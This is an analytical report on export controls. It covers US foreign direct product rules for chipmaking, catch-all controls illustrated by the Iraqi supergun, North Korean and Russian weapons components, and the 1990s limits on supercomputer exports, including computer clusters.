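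China's ambition to make its own chips predates the rule. BIS wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades. In the same document, it described Chinese efforts to respond to the restrictions by building alternative factories and funding domestic equipment makers. The restrictions most likely made an existing policy more urgent and gave companies such as Huawei, which had been content to buy from TSMC, a commercial reason to support it.

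### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the United States is regulating foreigners' dealings with each other. A Taiwanese foundry may sell a French design to a Chinese buyer with no American party to the sale. BIS replies that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is meant to restrict the products of US technology, software and commodities that could undermine national security. Defenders of the rule add that a foundry chooses to use American tools and can accept the conditions attached to them.

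This reply is strongest for the original national security rule, under which recipients of the technology gave a written promise, and weaker for a foundry that bought its machines years before BIS changed the rule. The EAR also state that complying with them does not excuse a company from foreign laws. Since 2021 China has had rules against complying with foreign measures that it considers unjustified, so a foundry with factories and customers there may have to choose between following US rules and following Chinese ones.

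Allies object that American officials are deciding what allied companies may sell. BIS has tried to address this by exempting countries that impose similar controls. In 2022, for its Russia controls, it exempted shipments from such countries, starting with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea was added within weeks, after agreeing to align its controls. The December 2024 rules for chip-making equipment also exempt exports from a list of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

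The exemptions let allied governments license their own companies and avoid duplicate paperwork, but they also put pressure on those governments. Dutch or South Korean ministers considering a new control know that the United States may apply its own if they decline. BIS applies pressure more bluntly in the November 2026 rule, threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements on chips and a lower status in the American export control system. Governments that cooperate on these terms may resent the rule as much as companies do, and a later American administration cannot assume that they will keep cooperating.

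Manufacturers also have an incentive to remove American tools, much as satellite makers designed out American parts. But one essential machine can be enough to bring a factory's products under a rule, so replacing half of the American machines brings the owner no legal benefit. This discourages companies in allied countries from replacing machines gradually, because they would bear the cost for years before seeing a benefit. A government willing to pay for a complete replacement, as China's is, has more reason to finish it.

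Finally, it may be hard to prove which tools a manufacturer used. Nobody can tell from a finished chip whether an American company made the machine that tested it. The foundry knows its machines but may not know whose technology was used to design them, and a distributor further along may know neither. The December 2024 rules make this harder, because the answer can depend on where a small control chip inside a large machine was made.

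BIS offers exporters a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain buyers or destinations. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns that companies should not rely on it as their only check. BIS can also notify a company directly that a foreign product is subject to a rule, and it must confirm any oral notice in writing within two working days. The notice settles the question for that company, but companies that receive no notice must still follow the rule.

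Proof has mattered less in chip manufacturing than this objection suggests, because almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. Officials and exporters can therefore start by assuming that a rule's product scope applies. If factories without American tools became common, BIS would need evidence about individual factories, many of them in countries that would not let its inspectors in.

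### Dependence on a few suppliers

That assumption is possible because a small number of companies supply the industry's tools. Three firms sell most of the software for designing advanced chips. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third, owned by Germany's Siemens, grew out of an American company. Three of the five largest makers of chip-making equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are also American. The other two, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, rely on American technology to some degree. ASML's most advanced machines, for example, use a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego.

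The number of suppliers matters more than their nationality. If twenty companies in ten countries sold equally good etching machines without American technology, a foundry could buy one and serve Huawei freely. The rule works only where replacing the tool would take years or leave the manufacturer with a clearly worse product.

The rule also works better when customers need the supplier repeatedly. A chip factory needs spare parts, repairs and new machines, so a foundry that breaks the rule risks losing access to them as well as being fined. Design software gives the United States similar leverage, because many companies buy it under licences that expire and renew them with a digital key. In December 2024 BIS clarified that it controls these keys in the same way as the software they unlock. If BIS adds a design company to the Entity List after the company has bought the software, a renewal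 key can require an export licence even though the original purchase did not.

This hold weakens gradually as customers stockpile machines, learn to maintain them without the supplier or find replacements, but legal coverage can end abruptly. A Chinese factory's sale of chips to Huawei may still be covered even if only one of the factory's essential machines is American-derived. If the factory replaces that machine, and neither its other tools nor the chip's designers use covered US technology or software, the same sale falls outside section 734.9, however advanced the chip is.

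## Weapons built from parts that no list covered, and the catch-all response

Control lists, the percentage test and the foreign direct product rule all depend on officials having identified a sensitive part, tool or buyer in advance. Investigators examining seized cargo and weapon wreckage keep finding parts that officials had not identified when the makers sold them. Governments responded by requiring licences based on the buyer's purpose and later, against Russia, by listing ordinary goods by customs code.

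### Pipes for Iraq

On 10 April 1990 customs officers at Teesport, in north-east England, detained eight large steel tubes bound for Iraq. Another 44 had already arrived there. The manufacturers had understood that the tubes were for a petrochemical plant, but Ministry of Defence experts who inspected the detained tubes concluded that they were parts of a gun "of a scale outside anything previously experienced", as the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament eight days later (Hansard, 1990). The tubes matched designs by Gerald Bull, an engineer whose Space Research Corporation operated from Belgium.

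In June 1988 the engineering firm Walter Somers asked the trade department whether it needed a licence to send metal tubes to Space Research Corporation. In July Sheffield Forgemasters asked about tubes that Iraq would use to make polyethylene, and in August Walter Somers asked about the same contract. The department said no licence was necessary. Ridley said that if the department had known the tubes' actual purpose, it would have required licences and refused them.

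The buyer disguised the orders by using the number of a real Iraqi petrochemical project, PC2, which a British government service had promoted to exporters, according to a written answer in Hansard (1990). Companies could freely export material for petrochemical works. Another answer in Hansard (1990) says that the department physically checked goods only if the exporter or customs asked it to, and relied on information that exporters were legally required to provide.

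Some warnings reached officials. Walter Somers reported that it had been approached about aiming equipment, and the department told the firm that it would not license it. Sir Hal Miller, a member of Parliament, said that more than two years before the seizure he had offered, on the firm's behalf, either to withdraw from the contract or to continue with it so that the authorities could trace it. The government maintained that it knew nothing of the gun project until autumn 1989, and nothing of the British companies' role until shortly before the seizure (Hansard, 1992). These accounts are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that officials treated the tubes and the aiming equipment as separate inquiries, and nobody asked why a petrochemical plant would need aiming equipment.

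The attempt to prosecute also failed. Customs wanted to try Peter Mitchell, who managed a company that had helped to make the parts, and the metallurgist Christopher Cowley. The Independent reported that lawyers put the chance of success below 50% and that the attorney general found the evidence inadequate. It is difficult to convict a seller who asked whether a licence was needed and was told it was not.

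### Foreign parts in a North Korean rocket

In December 2012 South Korea salvaged debris from North Korea's Unha-3 rocket. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014), a report on sanctions against North Korea, lists 14 types of foreign part in the debris. Excluding some electric cable, there were about 60 pieces, half of them amplifiers of one kind. The manufacturers were in Britain, China, South Korea, Switzerland, the United States and the former Soviet Union.

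Almost all were off-the-shelf goods that met none of the specifications on the UN's list of prohibited missile items. The closest match was a set of ball bearings, which the Soviet Union might have produced in the 1980s. Like the MTCR Annex, the UN list defines controlled bearings by four criteria, and these bearings met only some of them. The panel also thought a connector in the debris might fall under the newest edition of the list.

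The panel could trace only one type of part through its supply chain. A British manufacturer had sold five pressure transmitters in 2006 and 2010 to a Taiwan-registered company already known for illicit exports to North Korea. All the manufacturers the panel contacted said they had not sold the items to North Korean entities. The panel concluded that North Korea bought the parts over the counter or through intermediaries in other countries.

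A list may give an inspector little help in identifying weapons parts. In May 2013 a UN member state inspected another shipment, air cargo described as spare parts and relays for fishing and refrigerated ships. None of the items met the criteria of the prohibited lists, but all were spare parts or other goods for Scud missiles. The panel considered the shipment a violation because a separate UN embargo covers arms and related material even when they don't meet a list's technical criteria. It added that governments find subcomponents harder to judge than complete assemblies, and that some lack the necessary expertise.

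### Electronics in Russian missiles and Iranian-designed drones

Investigators have had a much larger sample from Ukraine. In *Silicon Lifeline*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined 27 modern Russian military systems. They found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, of which around 80 were subject to export controls, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. Roughly four-fifths of the kinds, though not necessarily of the individual pieces, were therefore uncontrolled. RUSI's later article *Technology Controls Can Strangle Russia* says the 80 were under US controls, so other countries may have listed some of the rest. Many of the parts also go into household goods such as microwaves, according to Reuters' *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022).

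Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons from battlefields, has recorded well over 12,000 components in Ukraine since the 2022 invasion. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes 2025) presents the organisation's findings from several samples. "Shahed-pattern" drones are the Iranian Shahed 136 and its Russian versions.

| Weapons | Parts in the sample | Where the parts came from |
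|---|---|---|
| Russian ballistic and cruise missiles | 3,211, together with the row below | 52.5% foreign, 36.2% Russian, 11.2% unknown |
| Russian drones | See the row above | 67.7% foreign, 7.4% Russian, 24.9% unknown |
| 20 Shahed-pattern drones | More than 1,400 with an identifiable maker | All but 15 foreign |
| One North Korean ballistic missile | More than 290 | All foreign |
| One Russian Kh-69 cruise missile | 466 | Almost half Russian |

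These samples are not random, because investigators can reach only part of the wreckage and some parts are too damaged to read. Hayes gives no overall percentage for uncontrolled parts, but the evidence supports the same conclusion as RUSI's. The investigators sent more than 1,500 trace requests, and manufacturers and governments often answered that the part had not been subject to export controls when it was sold. Very few components in the Shahed-pattern drones appeared to meet the MTCR's thresholds, although the complete drone, with a reported range of up to 2,000 km, falls within the regime's lower category.

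Not all of the parts come from the West. StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025) reports that the American share of identified Shahed components fell from 82% in 2022 to 57% in 2024. But a part's brand name only partly shows which government could have stopped its sale, because a company may design a chip in one country and have it made in another, and some parts are counterfeit.

### Catch-all controls

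Iraq's purchases in the 1980s gave governments a strong reason to adopt catch-all controls on unlisted goods. Ridley's statement suggests that British law could already have stopped the supergun tubes as parts of a weapon, but that officials lacked the information to apply it. A catch-all control also covers goods not specially made for a weapon, such as a standard pressure transmitter.

Licensing alone was not a safeguard either. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* documents that the US Commerce Department approved more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. Most were dual-use goods with a stated civilian purpose. An official who believes a false statement about an item's purpose will approve a listed item as readily as the British officials allowed the unlisted tubes.

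In EU law, Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 sets out the catch-all control. Hayes describes three forbidden uses:

- use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- use as parts for military goods that someone has exported from an EU country without authorisation.

An unlisted component needs a licence if the exporter is aware that it is meant for one of these uses or if the authorities have told the exporter so. Conflict Armament Research considers the catch-all article too narrow for components with many uses, because it gives more weight to where the end user is than to the possibility that someone will divert the goods after sale. EU law also defines arms embargoes in a way that excludes the EU's embargo on China, because member states adopted it under the older European Economic Community.

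In the United States, part 744 of the EAR controls exports by end use and end user. Section 744.3 covers rockets and unmanned aircraft, mainly for a group of 22 countries, and applies to every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary EAR99 goods. An American company may therefore need a licence to sell a commercial camera module if it knows the buyer will put it in a covered drone, but it can sell the same module to a toy maker in the same city without one.

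### What the seller has to know

Three terms decide when the duty begins.

**Knowledge** can include awareness of a high probability, as it does in the November 2026 remote-access rule. The EU and British controls use the word "aware". Hayes proposes a new control on both listed and unlisted goods that would also apply when the exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use.

A company **"is informed"** when the government notifies it that it needs a licence, whatever the company believes about the buyer. BIS did this in 2020, when it wrote to Applied Materials about sales to SMIC. This method lets officials act on intelligence that a seller could not have, but they must know which seller to write to before the goods leave.

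**A red flag** is a sign that the buyer's story may be false. In the May 2013 shipment, the consignee developed and sold advanced products for military and commercial customers, which did not fit the story that the goods were spare parts for fishing ships. A red flag does not prove a forbidden use, but a seller who sees one should find out more before shipping, and will find it hard to claim ignorance afterwards.

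The duty falls on the seller because the seller meets the buyer and sees the order. A licensing official usually sees neither, and no government could inspect every shipment of amplifiers. The government can also punish a seller at home far more easily than a foreign middleman. The supergun case shows the limit of this reasoning, because two manufacturers reported what the buyer had told them and it was false.

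It is weaker still for cheap electronics. In January 2025 an EU manufacturer explained why it could not trace a component that investigators had found in a North Korean missile. The product had many civilian uses, the company sold through several distributors, its mass-produced parts had no serial numbers, and it could not see later sales, including online ones. Distributors know more about the buyers but often lack the manufacturer's information about suspicious orders. Careful checks on a $40 sale can also cost more than the profit.

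Information about export restrictions can get lost when parts are resold. Britain has controls on aircraft parts that apply only to Iran, left over from the Iran–Iraq war. A British company that never sells to Iran has little reason to record which of its parts these controls cover. A foreign customer may then resell one of those parts to Iran and plausibly claim that nobody mentioned the restriction.

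The investigators found that hundreds of supply chains for parts from different manufacturers led back to a handful of large distributors. Checks on those distributors could cover many more parts than checks on each manufacturer, although a supply network that loses one distributor may move to another.

The United Nations added its own catch-all provision on North Korea in Resolution 2094 of 2013. By early 2014 the UN panel knew of no case in which a government had used it to stop a transfer, but thought it was too early to expect much effect.

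### A list of ordinary goods

In their controls on exports to Russia, governments went back to listing specific goods but chose much more ordinary ones. The European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up the Common High Priority List, which has 50 customs codes in its February 2024 version. Traders already declare these codes when goods cross a border.

| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits |
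| 2 | Wireless, satellite-navigation and some other electronics |
| 3.A | Further electronic components, including power converters |
| 3.B | Mechanical and other parts, including bearings and optics |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their components |

An MTCR entry describes a part by its performance, so a seller may need an engineer to classify the part. A customs code usually describes a broad kind of product. Code 854231, for example, covers processors and controllers, whether they go into a missile or a washing machine. A customs officer can identify a covered shipment from its declaration, without testing the goods, and a buyer can't avoid the control by ordering a slightly weaker processor, because the same code covers it.

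The drawback is that most trade in these goods has no connection with Russia, so officials cannot use the codes to justify restrictions on every destination. The list therefore serves as a warning and creates no offence by itself. Separate sanctions and export-control laws restrict the goods on it. The list is meant to make companies check buyers more carefully, partly because they know that enforcement officers are looking at the same codes.

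In Britain, a warning can become something closer to a duty. The authorities ask exporters to prove that they made proper checks, under threat of prosecution for breaching the Russia sanctions. Hayes objects that the law offers a defence to a company that had no reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that no law makes it an offence to fail to prevent diversion.

The list covers more than 90% of the components that Conflict Armament Research checked in a Kh-69, a North Korean missile and Shahed-pattern drones. Tier 1 alone accounted for about 40% of the Kh-69's components and more than 25% of those in the drones. Coverage is high partly because the list concentrates on goods that investigators had found to matter in weapons. However, the list does not bind sellers in countries that do not apply it, and much of the lower-technology production is in those countries.

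### Volume, price and routes

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026), published by the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, has the most recent estimates. It finds that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods has been down by more than half for an extended period, even though its arms industry needs more of them. Direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls have almost disappeared. China's share of the supply has risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75% now.

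Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so these figures rely on what other countries report selling to it. The paper estimates that they cover 97–98% of Russian imports, but data from the United Arab Emirates are missing and data from Hong Kong and Kazakhstan are partial. All three are suspected evasion routes, and unreported trade through them would make the fall look larger than it was.

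The results differ by product:

- **Machine tools.** This is the only tier in which Russia has increased its imports since the controls began. Most of its machines had come from coalition countries, and it now has little alternative to Chinese ones.
- **Power converters.** Chinese suppliers had replaced almost all of the coalition's sales by 2023.
- **Processors and other chips.** China did not fill the gap, but Hong Kong did, which could mean that coalition-made chips still reach Russia by another road.
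- **Network equipment.** Exports from Sweden, the United States and Latvia to Russia's customs-union partners rose, while those from the Netherlands, previously Russia's main supplier, did not. The authors found little evidence of diversion at scale through these countries for the list as a whole.

Case studies show the same shift towards China. KB Navis, which makes a satellite-navigation system found in several Russian missiles, stopped buying through Europe immediately after February 2022 and bought much more from a Chinese company. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) attributes at least $55 million of the sanctioned critical goods sent to Russia between 2024 and February 2025 to 55 Hong Kong companies. That is a small part of the trade. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) summarises an earlier Kyiv study that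 put Russia's imports of components critical to its military industry at more than $22 billion in ten months of 2023.

Prices have risen, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for the listed goods than China's other customers did (four times the price). Across all suppliers, the premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined. The two figures can both be right, for example if China sells a part to others for $1 and to Russia for $4 while the world average is $3. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average.

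The paper makes no claim about cause, and Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. But researchers at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reached a similar result by another method. They found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods going to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods going elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). This gap makes general inflation an unlikely explanation. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russia's ball bearing imports from China rose by 76% in value but fell by 13% in volume. The average price therefore roughly doubled.

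Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, find less disruption. They find that countries outside the sanctions have fully replaced the lost exports for two-thirds of strategic products. The total value of exports could still have fallen sharply if the products Russia could not replace were expensive ones such as chips, since a count of products gives a cheap connector the same weight as a processor. Emlinger and Lefebvre also find that Russia's new sources were cheaper than its old ones, which could reflect either lower-quality goods or good Chinese products at lower prices.

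None of these studies isolates the effect of the priority list. Coalition exports collapsed in 2022, when the controls came into force and many companies left the Russian market, so the later guidance on customs codes cannot have caused most of the fall.

### Did the controls fail, or did they make weapons harder to build?

The argument that export controls have failed starts with the weapons Russia still builds and the foreign parts in them. Hayes cites an estimate that Russia produced at least 4,700 Shahed-pattern drones at one site between January and August 2024. Ukraine counted more than 100,000 foreign components in the weapons Russia launched in a single attack in October 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *62 of the 140 foreign parts in this Russian missile were American*. New parts also arrive quickly. A Shahed that investigators recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a converter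 that a Chinese company had made that January. Kuzio, in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*, argues on similar grounds that Russia's arms industry has grown since 2022 by exploiting gaps in the sanctions.

The other reading is that the controls raised costs, slowed production and forced Russia to accept worse parts, and that total denial is the wrong standard for judging them. KSE Institute (2026) describes the aim of the 2022 controls as reducing Russia's ability to fight and to rebuild its army. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) concludes that sanctions have constrained the resources available for the war and raised its cost, but cannot replace support for Ukraine. KSE Institute (2023) had earlier found that Russia was missing some high-technology parts and that its substitutes were not always as good.

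The evidence for higher prices is strong, the evidence for lower quality is suggestive, and there is little direct evidence of delay. Price rises alone do not show how much the controls hurt, because the effect also depends on the listed parts' share of a weapon's cost. Suppose a $50,000 drone contains $10,000 worth of listed parts. If their price quadruples, the drone costs $80,000, an increase of 60%. In a $1 million missile with $50,000 worth of such parts, the same price rise adds only 15%, which a government at war will probably pay.

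Wreckage is also biased evidence, because it comes only from weapons that factories managed to finish, so it leaves out any drone that nobody built for lack of a chip. Ten thousand foreign parts in debris prove that the controls leaked, but they do not show how many more weapons Russia would have launched without the controls. The missing weapon is easier to see in the supergun case, because Ridley said that nobody could build a complete full-sized gun from the parts Britain had supplied. Eight large tubes made to order are much easier to stop than thousands of interchangeable chips.

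Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the two readings:

1. **Output against plans.** Russian production targets and monthly output, compared with periods when supplies of particular parts tightened, would show whether shortages stopped assembly lines. If output never slipped, the case for delay would be weak.
2. **Comparable weapons.** If the controls bite, production of weapons that depend on listed parts should have grown more slowly than production of weapons that do not. Money, labour and demand also affect both, so the two groups would have to be similar in those respects.
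3. **The age of parts.** Many components carry a production date. A growing gap between that date and the weapon's assembly would suggest that Russia was waiting for supplies or using up old stocks. The Shahed with the three-month-old converter points the other way, but it is one drone.
4. **Performance.** Failure rates and accuracy before and after a change of supplier would show whether substitutes were worse. Russian test records would be the best source, and outsiders are unlikely to see them during the war.

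The rising share of Russian parts in the Kh-69 missile does not by itself show that export controls forced substitution. Russian parts made up 29% of its components made in 2021, 90% of those made in 2023 and 94% of those made in 2024. But the missile left the factory between April and June 2024, and a Russian part can reach a Russian factory within weeks, while an imported one may spend a year with distributors. The newest parts in a Russian missile might therefore be mostly Russian even without controls. Investigators could test this by dating the parts in a missile built before 2022. If its newest parts were mostly foreign, the controls probably changed what Russian engineers used. Test records would still be needed to show whether the Russian replacements were any worse.

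## Clustered computers and plug-in encryption: two digital precedents

Building a weapon from uncontrolled parts still takes engineers who can make the parts work together. In the 1990s, US officials faced two kinds of digital goods that customers could assemble with much less effort. A buyer could link ordinary computers into a powerful one, or add strong encryption to a program that an American company had shipped without it.

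### A single number for a computer's power

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. Personal computers made that impractical because manufacturers around the world sold millions of them through many dealers. The Commerce Department began lifting controls on personal computers in January 1985 but kept them on high-performance computers, which governments used to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines.

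*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how officials measured these machines. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control a list of about ten specific machines. New models made the list outdated, and in 1991 the two governments replaced it with a performance figure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). An exporter calculated the figure from the hardware's design without running any program. The formula took the speed of each processor, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine.

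The US government then raised the limit again and again.

| Date | Limit | What the limit decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 Mtops | Which machines counted as supercomputers |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Which exports to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, needed a licence |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops for all buyers, up from 20,000 for civilian ones | The same |
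| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | The same |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | The same |

Before 1996, a buyer of a supercomputer in a sensitive country might have to accept 24-hour surveillance of the machine or an audit of the programs it ran. From 1996, the limits depended on which of four tiers a country was in. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. The early and later performance thresholds therefore had different legal effects, but the threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years.

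### What officials could still control

Goodman and colleagues argued that the policy made sense only if some problem of great importance to national security required a high-performance computer, a country of concern had the skill to work on that problem, and officials could control the machines in practice.

To test the last condition, the study looked for the performance level below which control no longer worked. A $10 million supercomputer is easy to trace because its maker sells a few dozen and sends its own staff to install them. A mid-range server is much harder to trace. Outside dealers had sold several thousand servers from one family, and an owner could upgrade one by switching it off and inserting extra processor boards. Owners then resold the machines on second-hand markets. The study put the level below which control failed at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it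 to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000.

The study compared this with the needs of military users. One group of research applications began at roughly 7,000 Mtops. Another group, used in military operations, began at about 10,000 Mtops and included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. Controls could therefore still protect some applications in 1995, but the study forecast that ordinary servers would reach 7,000 Mtops within about two years.

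They also considered clusters, groups of ordinary computers that work on one task over a network. They found most clusters uncontrollable because builders used standard workstations and networks and free software. But they did not base the level on clusters, because a cluster's total Mtops overstates what it can do. Standard networks passed data between machines 10 to 100 times less effectively than the connections inside an integrated supercomputer.

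Suppose a calculation takes one workstation 1,600 hours. If it splits into 16 independent parts, 16 workstations finish in 100 hours. If the parts have to exchange results at every step and the machines spend three-quarters of their time waiting, the job takes 400 hours. Clusters therefore did well at image analysis and badly at weather prediction. The paper called for a separate study of networked systems, which it expected to remain a problem for export controls.

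According to Georgia Tech, where Goodman later worked, *Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for the relaxation that President Clinton announced in October 1995. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* that the Stanford study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. The study, done in only about three months, had itself acknowledged part of this, calling the data on military applications inadequate.

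*Concerns Over High Performance Computer* reports that the Defense Department warned of another gap. A foreign buyer could order a machine below the 7,000 Mtops limit and later add processors that each rated below 2,000, without having to tell anyone.

A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The researchers had trouble finding applications that met all three conditions strongly. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, noted that the 1995 team had correctly predicted that machines above 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. The Bureau also listed the ability to network smaller systems among the study's key findings.

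### GAO on clusters of uncontrolled machines

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control of individual computers "ineffective". An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit the president set in August 2000. One cluster pictured in GAO's report was in a research centre in India, where buyers needed licences for computers above the limit. Another Indian facility, which was on the Entity List, advertised computers it had built by linking workstations with commercial equipment.

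Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers. On that estimate, someone who had spent $200,000 on uncontrolled machines could link them for another $20,000 to $60,000. The software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming.

Comparing 70,000 with 28,000 Mtops overstates how much clusters undermined the limit. GAO warned against multiplying one machine's Mtops by the number of machines in a cluster, and Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best integrated parallel computers. If that ratio holds for machines with the same rating, a 70,000 Mtops cluster did no more work than an integrated machine of about 23,000 Mtops, which was below the limit. Clusters were also harder to run than to build, because staff had to schedule jobs and move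 data by hand, although this mattered less where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems could not be divided into parts. But clusters were improving quickly, and a foreign laboratory whose problem could be divided had little reason to apply for a licence.

GAO also collected twelve ideas for repairing the system, most of which did not deal with clusters. Several of them are natural first responses to any control that buyers can defeat by combining parts:

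- **Count processors.** This is simpler than calculating Mtops, but computer engineers did not agree on what a processor was.
- **Rate a machine by its maximum.** A computer sold with one processor and three empty slots would count as a four-processor machine. This closes the gap that worried the Defense Department, but an owner can still link several complete computers.
- **Control the connections.** Manufacturers around the world sold network switches and interface cards cheaply. Industry representatives thought that only some high-end proprietary equipment was controllable.
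- **Control the software.** Anyone could download the Linux operating system and some clustering programs. Owners of the most sensitive military programs already kept them secret.

Commerce and Defense largely accepted GAO's findings but rejected its proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter. GAO asked for documents describing this work and received none.

### Why the limits kept rising

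Officials originally argued that denying an adversary powerful computers would slow its weapons programmes. By 2000 they were also arguing that a limit below the performance of mass-market computers protected nothing. In his August 2000 report, the president predicted that eight-processor computers of about 26,000 Mtops would be widely available early in 2001, and the new limit of 28,000 Mtops was just above that. The Commerce Department added that the best protection was for the American military to keep its own access to the latest technology.

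Computer makers complained that officials reviewed the limits too rarely, so companies selling ordinary workstations were treated as supercomputer exporters. GAO, by contrast, complained that the government raised the limits without studying the military consequences. The August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that had run on computers below the new limit.

Clustering did not determine the export limits in 2000, but in January 2001 the government used it as an argument for relaxing them. LinuxSecurity's *US Government Throws in Towel on Computer Export Limits* reports that the Clinton administration acknowledged it could do little to stop other countries from building powerful systems out of networked machines. In *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, a message to other cluster builders, Lindahl (2001) pointed out that the government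 had left clustering software uncontrolled, and he thought controlling it would have thrown the market into chaos. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) again found the government's justification inadequate. The Bush administration also cited clustering when it raised the limit a year later, IT World Canada reported, and GAO objected that the administration had relied too heavily on evidence from industry associations.

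The ease of combining ordinary computers affected the outcome more than foreign availability did. In 1995 nearly all the important processors came from American companies or from foreign companies making American designs under licence. In principle, the United States had the kind of leverage over suppliers that later made the foreign direct product rule work against Huawei. But it could have stopped clusters only by controlling the processors themselves, which computer companies expected to make in the tens of thousands a month for civilian customers. The commercial cost was too high, so officials controlled finished machines instead, and buyers with enough ordinary computers could link them together rather than buy a controlled one.

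### Adjusted peak performance

By 2005 officials also considered the measure itself out of date. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that CTP greatly overstated systems built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. Exporters sometimes needed confidential design details to calculate the figure, and experts still disagreed about the answer. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement unanimously accepted a US and Japanese replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), which BIS put into force on 24 April 2006. The formula is:

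APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the highest rate at which a processor can add and multiply 64-bit numbers, the format that scientific computing often needs. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because vector processors reach a larger share of their peak speed on real programs. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations per second. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is with shorter ones. This is one reason BIS needed a different measure, total processing performance, for AI chips in 2022.

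BIS's guide works through an ordinary processor that completes 2.6 billion cycles a second and produces two results per cycle. Its rate is 0.0052 teraflops, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. The same processor appears in two systems:

| System | Processors | APP |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 4 | 0.00624 |
| 1,024 such servers linked by Ethernet, the standard office network | 4,096 | 0.00624 |
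| Cray XT3 supercomputer, with its own specially designed network | 4,096 | 6.39 |

The Cray is more than eight times the 2006 limit of 0.75. The cluster is below 1% of that limit and would stay there with a million servers, because exporters do not add up processors across a standard network. BIS applies this rule to Ethernet and to some much faster commercial networks, such as InfiniBand. Exporters must add up every processor if the system uses a proprietary high-performance network. BIS describes this approach as consistent with its earlier practice under CTP.

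The distinction follows the practical limits that GAO's experts had described. Governments can supervise the few companies that supply specially designed networks, while anyone can buy Ethernet equipment. The distinction is also a fair but crude guide to performance, since better connections make a system useful for more kinds of problem. However, the rule does not account for how well a particular standard network performs, so it becomes less accurate as commercial networks improve. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* had already defined high-performance computers to include clusters of easily available machines.

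The control list does cover some parts designed to be combined. Entry 4A003.c covers electronic assemblies specially designed or modified to raise performance by combining processors, if the combination would exceed the APP limit. Suppose the limit is 8 weighted teraflops, the figure in an older edition of BIS's rules, and a company makes boards of 2 weighted teraflops each. If it designed the boards to work together in groups of up to eight, a full system would reach 16, and the entry can cover a single board shipped alone. If the largest system that can use the boards holds three, the total is 6 and the entry does not apply.

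Whether the entry applies therefore depends on the system the maker had in mind, much as it does for a bracket under "specially designed." The entry does not cover an ordinary server, which its maker intended to work by itself. If a buyer links a thousand such servers, the buyer has designed the cluster, and the seller has shipped nothing the entry covers.

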